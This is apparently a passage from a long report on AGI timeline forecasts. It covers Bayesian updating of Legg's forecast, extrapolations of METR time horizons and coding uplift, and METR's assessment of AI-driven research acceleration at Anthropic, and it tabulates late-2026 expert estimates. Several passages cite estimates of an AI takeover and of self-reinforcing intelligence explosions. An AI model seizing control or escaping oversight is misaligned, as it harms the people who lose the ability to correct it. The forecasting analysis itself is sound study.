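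The forecasters made the same complaint about press coverage. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's January median more exactly as December 2030, and says that the group "cannot confidently predict a specific year". Several newspapers had compared the group's old modal prediction with its new model's output at median settings, or with Kokotajlo's new median. Comparing the old mode with his new median exaggerated his change of mind, because the mode comes before the median in a forecast with a long tail of later dates. His median had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030.

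People who don't give their full probability distribution can also seem to disagree when they don't. Someone worried about catastrophe may point out that AI could transform the world within a few years, and a more cautious colleague may reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely than just a few. Both remarks are true under Ord's own distribution, so these two people could hold exactly the same beliefs.

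### How the forecast changes when only time passes

A forecast with a fixed deadline goes out of date even if nothing happens. Each year without AGI rules out some of the futures the forecaster thought possible, so the forecaster has to redistribute the probability among those that remain.

Legg's forecast of December 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, makes a good worked example. The log-normal curve that fits it, counted from the start of 2010, has a spread s of about 0.35 and a median wait m of about 16.9 years, which puts the median in early December 2026. The chance that AGI arrives within t years is

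F(t) = Φ(ln(t/m) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a function in every spreadsheet. It gives 50.4 percent by the end of 2026 (t = 17), 56.9 percent by the end of 2027 and 62.9 percent by the end of 2028.

Now suppose that 2026 ends without AGI. The first 50.4 percent of the probability has gone, and the remaining 49.6 percent has to count as the whole. The general rule, for a deadline of t years when a years have already passed, is

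chance = (F(t) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a)).

For 2027 this comes to 6.5 / 49.6, or about 13 percent. For the two years to the end of 2028 it is 12.5 / 49.6, or about 25 percent. The new median is mid-2031, about four and a half years later than the old one.

Since the start of 2010, the chance of AGI by the 2028 deadline has fallen from 63 to 25 percent, so a forecaster using this curve should be less confident about 2028 than before. They should also be more alert to AGI arriving in the next 12 months, because the chance for each coming year has risen. The curve gives under 5 percent for 2020 if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2019, and 13 percent for 2027 if it has not arrived by the end of 2026.

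Getting from 13 percent to Legg's recent figure of 65 percent takes evidence. The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the new evidence if AGI is going to arrive in 2027, divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI isn't. Raising the odds from 13/87 (0.15) to 65/35 (1.86) requires a likelihood ratio of about 12. A set of research breakthroughs would be strong enough, for example, if it had a 60 percent chance of appearing in futures where AGI arrives in 2027 and a 5 percent chance in the others. If Legg's "before 2028" loosely meant the end of 2028, the starting probability is 25 percent and the required ratio is only about 5.5.

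By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who repeats the same chance for the same deadline year after year is, in effect, becoming more optimistic. When Legg restated his 50 percent in October 2023, the passage of time alone had brought the old curve's chance for the end of 2028 to just under half. That chance had fallen to 35 percent by December 2025 and to 28 percent by September 2026, when CNA relayed that he was still comfortable with 50. To stay at 50 percent then, he needed favourable evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6.

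All of this depends on the shape of the curve and on the start date. Legg gave no start date with the 2009 forecast, so the start of 2010 is an assumption. The table shows the results under other assumptions, supposing in each case that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's blog, counted from 2010 | 13% | 25% |
| Legg's blog, counted from 2000 | 11% | 21% |
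| Legg's blog, counted from 2012 | 14% | 27% |
| Legg's questionnaire of 2011 | about 7% | about 13% |
| A rule counted from 1956 | about 1% | about 3% |

Changing the starting point for Legg's blog forecast makes little difference, but using his questionnaire answers instead of the blog forecast makes a large one. Those answers have a longer tail, which leaves less probability for any one year. Starting from them, he would need a likelihood ratio of about 26 to reach 65 percent before 2028.

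The last row comes from a much cruder method, which uses no information about AI except its age. A contributor to *Forecasting thread* expected the remaining wait for AGI to be about as long as the time since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, a founding event for AI research. Sixty-four years had passed, so the median wait was another 64, with a 25 percent chance that AGI would arrive in the first 21. Under this rule, each year without AGI moves the median date two years later. The same contributor thought AGI had an even chance of arriving between 2028 and 2045 if current machine learning could scale all the way to it.

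In 2009 Legg was forecasting "roughly human level AGI", and in 2026 he was forecasting minimal AGI. The older phrase may have meant something more demanding, so the ratio of 12 may compare chances for two different events. The Decoder reports that Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so one could allow for the difference by moving the whole 2009 curve three to six years earlier. This raises the chance for 2027 only to about 15 or 16 percent and leaves the likelihood ratio at about 10. The effect is small because the shift also moves probability to years before 2027, and that probability no longer counts once 2026 has ended without minimal AGI.

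The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees AGI has not arrived. Anyone who thinks GPT-6 Astra met the 2009 description would say that AGI arrived around the median date of Legg's forecast, so the calculation would not apply to them.

### Acting on an even chance

Someone who accepts a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is treating two quite different futures as equally likely. In one, AGI arrives within about two years, with mostly the same governments and companies as today. In the other, it arrives later, perhaps in 2029 or 2045, or never. A plan that works in only one of these futures has a 50 percent chance of failing.

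Writing a book illustrates the trade-off. In *Broad timelines*, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from first plan to real influence, and he gives transformative AI roughly a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. On his odds, a book about AI would probably come out in time to matter. Someone with much shorter timelines might publish the argument as essays first and turn them into a book later, which would be useful whether transformative AI arrives early or late.

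For a serious risk, the chance that justifies preparation can be far below 50 percent. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking when

p > C / L,

where p is the probability of the event, C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would prevent if the event occurred. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million is worth taking at anything above 5 percent. Ord compares a government minister who picks whichever timeline is most convenient to a mayor whose town has a 20 percent chance of a volcanic eruption next year. The experts consider it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, but that doesn't entitle the mayor to assume it will.

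A forum post, *AI risk timelines*, takes this reasoning further and argues that forecasters should lead with the year by which they give AGI a 10 percent chance. It borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if there were a 10 percent chance of aliens landing this year, humanity would be doing a great deal more than it is now. This change of headline would narrow some disagreements. Kokotajlo's early-2026 median was 2030 and Ord's was 2038, but their 10 percent dates were only about two years apart, at 2027 and roughly 2029. (Their events differ somewhat, so the comparison is approximate.)

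The 10 percent date is a better guide to precautions that risk little than to those that risk a lot. A company can write an emergency plan for AGI in 2027 and lose very little if AGI doesn't come. But a student who abandons a degree, or a campaigner who tells the public that the end is two years away, loses something valuable in the 90 percent of cases where it doesn't. Ord worries that people working on AI risk may have moved from hedging against early arrival to betting on it. He thinks that if transformative AI takes until 2035, the public may have dismissed their warnings by then.

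Waiting for certainty is also risky. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until AI's effects have already arrived, when only the bluntest responses would be left. Estimating the risk takes more than a forecast of when AI will arrive. Christiano's 50 percent chance of an AI takeover assumes that people build very powerful AI without restraint, so it has to be multiplied by the chance that they do. Someone who accepts his estimate but sees only a 10 percent chance that people will do this by the end of 2028 should put a 5 percent chance on a takeover by AI built before 2029.

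## Deriving a date from evidence about AI progress

Most forecasters who expect AGI by about 2028 reach the date by extrapolation. They choose something measurable that has been growing, decide how large it must be when the milestone arrives, and work out how long the growth will take. For a quantity that doubles at a steady rate,

wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present value).

Researchers can measure the present value and estimate the doubling time from past growth. The threshold is harder to estimate because nobody has seen the milestone yet. Forecasters who give later dates often accept the measurements but doubt that they reflect performance on real work, or that the growth can last. Others start from how long AI research has already taken instead of from the trends.

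### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. As Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported, METR timed human experts on 170 tasks, from spotting a suspicious file to eight-hour programming jobs, and tested 13 models on the same tasks. The longer a task took people, the less often the models succeeded. A model's 50% horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes, and models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR calculated that the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between late 2028 and early 2031.

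Growth has since sped up to about tenfold a year, from threefold before 2024, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. In May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* put its horizon at about 4 hours at 80% success. The table extends both horizons from March 2026.

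| Threshold | Growing tenfold a year | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours), 50% success | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| A working month, 80% success | October 2027 | May 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | April 2028 | April 2030 |
| A working year, 80% success | November 2028 | June 2031 |

The first date, for example, requires log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. At tenfold growth a year, each doubling takes about 3.6 months, so 3.4 doublings take about a year.

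The dates span more than four years, though they all describe the same model. They depend on the assumption that the milestone arrives when AI can complete tasks of a particular length at a particular success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that they don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The choice of success rate can matter as much as the length. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore makes the date about a year later at the faster growth rate, or two years later at the slower one.

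METR's measurements are also reaching their limit. METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so every date in the table extends the trend beyond the range METR trusts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Naam describes how Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, instead estimated a horizon of 30 to 40 hours from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. This estimate assumes that the index and the horizon are still related as they were among weaker models.

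Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to this approach in 2025, arguing that METR's study provided little evidence about AGI. That still seems right, since the tasks came mainly from software, but the objection is weaker against forecasts of an Automated Coder.

### Measured research speed-up

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at a leading company. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1.

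Kokotajlo's median inputs make a short worked example. He put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) at five months, and the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists at 20. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Input changed | Reason for trying it | Automated Coder |
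|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32 | The group's full model | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | The top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | Staff surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 10 months | Growth at half Kokotajlo's rate | Early 2030 |

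The choice of threshold moves the date by only a few months, which is the main advantage over time horizons. The doubling time matters far more, and it comes largely from asking employees how much AI helps them. People are poor judges of this. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had lengthened it by 19 percent, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

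The later METR study behind the 1.2 in the table found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk working without it. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that if the code is of similar quality, a researcher's output must have more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree.

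Exaggeration does limited damage to the forecast if it stays constant. If staff always report twice the true value of (uplift − 1), correcting for this adds one doubling, which makes the forecast date five months later. But if they exaggerate more with each impressive new model, part of the reported growth isn't real and the estimated doubling time is too short.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

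Faster employees don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a company may run short of good ideas or computing power for experiments. METR therefore tried to measure the progress itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

Anthropic gave METR's staff eleven weeks of access, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, and internal surveys. They also held about fifteen interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

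The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this figure includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's estimate without the newest models was 1.7.

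Overall, METR's staff judge that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is reasonable for this range to be wider than the statistical interval, because the interval can't account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

#### What caused the acceleration

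METR is confident that the company's training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not start growing faster. According to Rodriguez's summary of the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have set off the acceleration, but they don't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does little of the work autonomously. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff also rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the newest model when asked in informal Slack polls, and that METR treated this as very weak evidence.

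The 80 percent applies only to the extra progress. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate adds 0.9 times the old rate, and 80 percent of 0.9 is 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same calculation with METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.6 times.

METR acknowledges that its estimate may be too high. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. The LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos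 models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the data well.

The estimate may also be too low, because some of the growth rates had recently risen again and automating more of the research could speed it up further. METR saw no sign of a shortage of algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its staff changed their minds about these limits several times during the assessment and are not confident in the conclusion.

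#### The redactions

Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts included most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

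Both men may be right, but an outsider can compare the 1.9 with the scores of released models and has to take the 80 percent on trust. The 80 percent matters more for dates, because acceleration caused by AI can lead to further acceleration, whereas acceleration from hiring stops when the hiring does.

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that the company already meets this definition. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

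### The share of research that AI leads

A third approach measures how much of the research AI already does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sorts the company's research work by how much of it AI carries out. Under human supervision, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent by August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

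Almost any kind of curve can pass through two data points. A straight line from 1 percent in February through 26 percent in August reaches 100 percent in February 2028. If the share instead follows an S-curve through the same points, as the spread of a new technology often does, it passes 90 percent at the end of January 2027 and 99 percent four months later. Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, falls between the two. In it, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

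The method assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones were. People hand over the easiest work first, so the last tenth may take longer to automate than the first nine tenths. That tenth also limits the speed-up. If AI did 90 percent of the work (measured by the time people used to spend on it) instantly, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. If AI did 26 percent, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If METR's estimate is right, most of the speed-up it found must therefore come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

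### The AI Futures Project's extrapolations of 10 November

Five days after METR published its findings, Lifland and colleagues used them to estimate when AI would reach their milestone for automated research, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). They assumed the 1.7-fold AI-driven acceleration and applied six methods.

| Method | Date for SAR | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty | Taste keeps improving at the recent rate |
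| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff judge their own speed-up consistently |
| Extend the automation levels at Anthropic | Late 2027 | The remaining tasks are no harder to automate |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | December 2027 using self-reports; July 2027 if the speed-up all came in the past year | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the last |
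| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Software improvements alone can sustain an explosion in AI progress |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate is right, and so is the model's account of automation |

The last method uses the full model, which simulates AI progress thousands of times with different settings. The group kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 and took the median date from those. Very few runs qualified, so the February date comes from runs that are unusual for the model. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

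The six methods give dates within about 18 months of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods used independent sources. Most of them rely on figures from Anthropic, so an error in those figures would move several of the dates together.

These dates are also for automated research, and the dates for AGI may differ. Of the six, the group considers only the full model suitable for forecasting much beyond SAR, because it includes how automation affects the pace of later progress. Someone forecasting Legg's minimal AGI would also need to justify the inference that a system that runs experiments well can handle everyday cognitive tasks.

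### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam makes the strongest empirical case for later dates. In September 2026 OpenAI published month-by-month success rates for its AI on real research tasks of different lengths inside the company. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI extended its own in November. The AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

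Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes much of the gap to benchmark design. Benchmark tasks must be ones that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the ambiguity of real research.

Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference reduces Naam's ratios to about 3 and 4. Even without that adjustment, steady growth of tenfold a year would close a 33-fold gap in 18 months. Naam notes that a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings.

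His more serious claim is that the horizon on real work is also growing more slowly. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. If that continues, the gap will widen each month. Even if the real-work horizon grew tenfold a year from 16 minutes in October 2026, it would not reach a working month until August 2029. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach a working month in March 2032.

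Four months is a short record, though, and researchers choose which tasks to give the AI. If they assign it messier problems as they come to trust it, its success rate at a given task length could stay flat even as the AI improves. Naam's figures are also consistent with METR's finding, because an assistant that can reliably do only 16-minute pieces of work might still double the pace of research if people give it hundreds of pieces a day. Naam has good evidence that AI is far from replacing researchers, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds them up.

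### Feedback loops, chips and power

The earliest dates depend on AI progress speeding up further progress. Cotra observes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. As a simplified example, suppose a year's worth of progress at the old pace now takes six months, and each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before. The waits are then 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 12 months.

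Whether progress can compound like this is a separate question from whether it is currently fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages, and asks whether it could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power:

1. Better AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back.
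3. More effort produces better AI, though discoveries may get harder to find.

Let g be the size of the improvement each pass through the loop produces, as a multiple of the previous improvement. An initial improvement of 1 is followed by g, then g², then g³. If g is 0.5, the improvements shrink toward zero and their total approaches 2, twice the initial improvement. If g is 0.8, the total approaches 5. If g is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

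METR's report made Davidson much more confident in the first stage but changed his view of the second only a little. He argues that a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest claims that compute is already the bottleneck, but that a compute shortage could still slow progress later. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, in which case researchers would need more chips to use them. His timelines became clearly shorter, while his estimate of the chance of a self-sustaining explosion rose only moderately.

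Compute matters to the slower trends as well, because companies were rapidly adding chips throughout the period those trends cover. METR found that compute growth did not speed up, but compute was still growing. AI can suggest a new training method overnight, but factories, data centres and power lines take much longer to build. A shortage of money or electricity could therefore slow the trends even if AI kept getting better at research.

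*METR Time Horizons* identifies one such limit that doesn't depend on construction. It attributes the recent tenfold growth partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A company that uses 1 percent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50 times by taking compute from other training. Once reinforcement learning uses half the compute, its share can at most double. The post therefore projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, although its median forecast still put AGI only three years away.

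*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate rises even if neither company's growth accelerates.

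### Base rates and reference classes

A base-rate forecast uses the frequency of similar events in the past and leaves out current trends. Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the crude rule gives about a 3 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028. To raise that to 50 percent, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 30.

The result depends on whether one counts years or research effort. The rule treats every year since 1956 alike, though far more people and computers work on AI now than in the 1960s. Applied to research effort instead, the rule gives even odds that the remaining effort will exceed all the effort so far. If total effort doubles every two years, the next two years will contain as much effort as all the years before them, so the rule gives a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028. The chance is 24 percent if the total doubles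 every five years and 13 percent if it doubles every ten.

A base rate also depends on an assumption about progress. Someone who offers 3 percent as the cautious answer has assumed that a year of research in 1965 brought AGI as much closer as a year in 2026. The base rate is still useful, because a forecaster who departs from it has to name the evidence that justifies doing so.

### From several dates to one probability

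A forecaster who finds some merit in each approach can weight them. One might give a weight of 50 percent to the view that the research speed-up continues, 30 percent to Naam's view that real work lags well behind, and 20 percent to the rule counted from 1956. If these views give AGI an 80, 30 and 3 percent chance by the end of 2028, the combined forecast is

0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 3% ≈ 50%.

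The weights and the first two probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows that someone can arrive at "50 percent by 2028" even if none of the views they combine gives a 50 percent chance. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the first view to the second would lower the forecast to 40 percent. New evidence about which method works could therefore change the forecast more than another good benchmark score.

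### Measurements that would separate the methods

| Point of disagreement | Measurement that would decide it |
|---|---|
| Whether the time-horizon trend continues beyond 16 hours | Results from several models on new tasks that take people weeks, with specialists timed on the same tasks |
| Whether staff reports track the real speed-up | A trial inside a laboratory that assigns projects at random to the newest model or a year-old one, and compares finished results |
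| Whether benchmarks reflect real work | Success rates on a random sample of internal tasks, with difficulty rated beforehand and outsiders marking the results, repeated every quarter |
| Whether the last research tasks are harder to automate | The share of work AI leads, reported separately for the tasks that people rated hardest at the start |
| Whether AI caused the acceleration at Anthropic | Unredacted figures for staff, spending, data and compute alongside the index, from several companies |
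| Whether the feedback loop sustains itself | The pace of algorithmic progress in teams that get better AI but no extra computing power |

Nearly all of these require access that only the companies can grant. Anthropic says it will embed outside evaluators from several organisations and let them monitor measures such as the share of research that AI leads. Quarterly results that those evaluators could publish would help most in assessing Naam's objection. If the real-work horizon kept growing slowly through 2027, that would be strong evidence against the dates in the AI Futures Project's table.

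## What forecasters and expert panels say in late 2026

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and within three weeks several prominent forecasters had published new estimates. The large surveys collected their answers well before then, one as early as December 2024. A forecast of 2027 and a survey median of 2042 or 2050 were therefore made at different times, and they usually refer to different events.

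### Individual forecasters

Three of the November estimates come from two episodes of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed development. Eleven days later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who has long argued for later dates. Old predictions also still circulate. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 as missed.

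| Who | When stated | Milestone | Estimate | Type | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR (automated AI research) | "Likely" in 2027 | Odds in words | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI (better than top experts) | 35 to 65% before 2028 | Probability | Presumably the same |
| Christiano, to Patel | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1/3 within a year | Probability | No slowdown |
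| Kokotajlo, to Patel | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 | Probability | No substantial slowdown |
| Erdil, to Patel | 27 November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 | Probability | None stated |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Rough probability | None stated for 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | Date only | None stated |
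| Toby Ord, in *Broad timelines* | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | Probability | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, in *Broad timelines* | January and February 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | "Most likely" 2026 or 2027; "almost certainly" by 2030 | Odds in words | None stated |
| Elon Musk, in AI Forecast Ledger | 2024 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Date only (missed) | None stated |
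| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade away | Date only | None stated |
| Gary Marcus | September 2026 | AGI | GPT-6 Astra isn't AGI | Verdict only | Not applicable |
| Yann LeCun | September 2026 | Human-level AI | Large language models won't lead to it | Verdict only | Not applicable |

The AI Futures forecasters changed their minds quickly. In August, Kokotajlo, whose model-based forecast was the most aggressive of theirs, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November and a 50 percent chance that SAR would arrive before 2029. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Eli Lifland moved his median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. The "35 to 65 percent" for TED-AI is probably the range of the forecasters' separate estimates. If so, some of them think TED-AI will probably miss the deadline. Legg's 65 percent for minimal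 AGI before 2028 came two weeks later.

Christiano's one-in-three estimate is closer to their range than it looks. His one-year forecast ends in mid-November 2027, six weeks before the AI Futures deadline. At a constant monthly risk, one in three by mid-November is equivalent to about 37 percent by the end of December. He also describes a more demanding event, AI "much better than humans at almost everything", so he might give TED-AI a probability a few percentage points higher.

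That same month Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, where his dates sounded later. He said that if progress since 2018 was any guide, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He added that AI might speed up its own development, which was a further reason to expect fast progress. A journalist could therefore quote him accurately for either 2027 or 2030. His most quotable line, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, is about yet another event. He told the audience that no model or reference class could supply a number for that risk, so any figure was a subjective opinion.

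Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has moved his date closer, from five to ten years away in December 2025, to around 2030 or sooner in May 2026, to 2028 or 2029 in October. He gave no probability with any of these estimates, so a listener can't tell whether 2028 is his median, his most likely year or the earliest date he finds plausible.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, did express odds in words, but his two statements differ. In January 2025 he called 2026 or 2027 the most likely date. A month later he said "possibly" for those years and "almost certainly" for 2030. Someone who gave a 40 percent chance by the end of 2027 and 95 percent by 2030 could have made the second statement but perhaps not the first. Both statements are nearly two years old, so neither is good evidence of what he thinks now.

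The sceptics' statements are harder to translate into dates. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, did estimate how far away human-level AI is, but LeCun's and Marcus's statements give no probability for 2028. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to the method, and someone could share his objection while expecting a different method to succeed by 2030. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies' claims, was judging a model that already existed.

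### Four groups and how they were chosen

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel, known as LEAP, every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), so it can ask the same people the same question again. Technical AI researchers are a minority of the panel's experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. The survey also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

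The institute asked about AGI dates in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, under the institute's demanding definition. Assuming this happens, the median expert date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median date was 2047.

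The experts' even-odds date is later than 2050 once the assumption goes. A 50 percent chance overall requires 62.5 percent on the conditional curve, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Halfway between the 50 percent point at 2050 and the 75 percent point at 2065 is about 2057. The chance by 2039 likewise falls from 25 to 20 percent. (This treats several separate medians as if one person had given them, so it is approximate.)

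The panel expects a lot from AI despite its late AGI date. The institute also asked where AI would rank by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological impact. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that it would matter at least as much as agriculture did. Their forecasts imply only a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, so they apparently expect AI to transform society before it passes the institute's test, or before most panellists agree that it has.

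They also expected progress to slow. The median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030, while the median superforecaster gave the same odds for 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, just before the survey closed. Naam's later figure is about 4 hours. Even if METR's figure doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The panel's next wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions, so it did not update the AGI dates.

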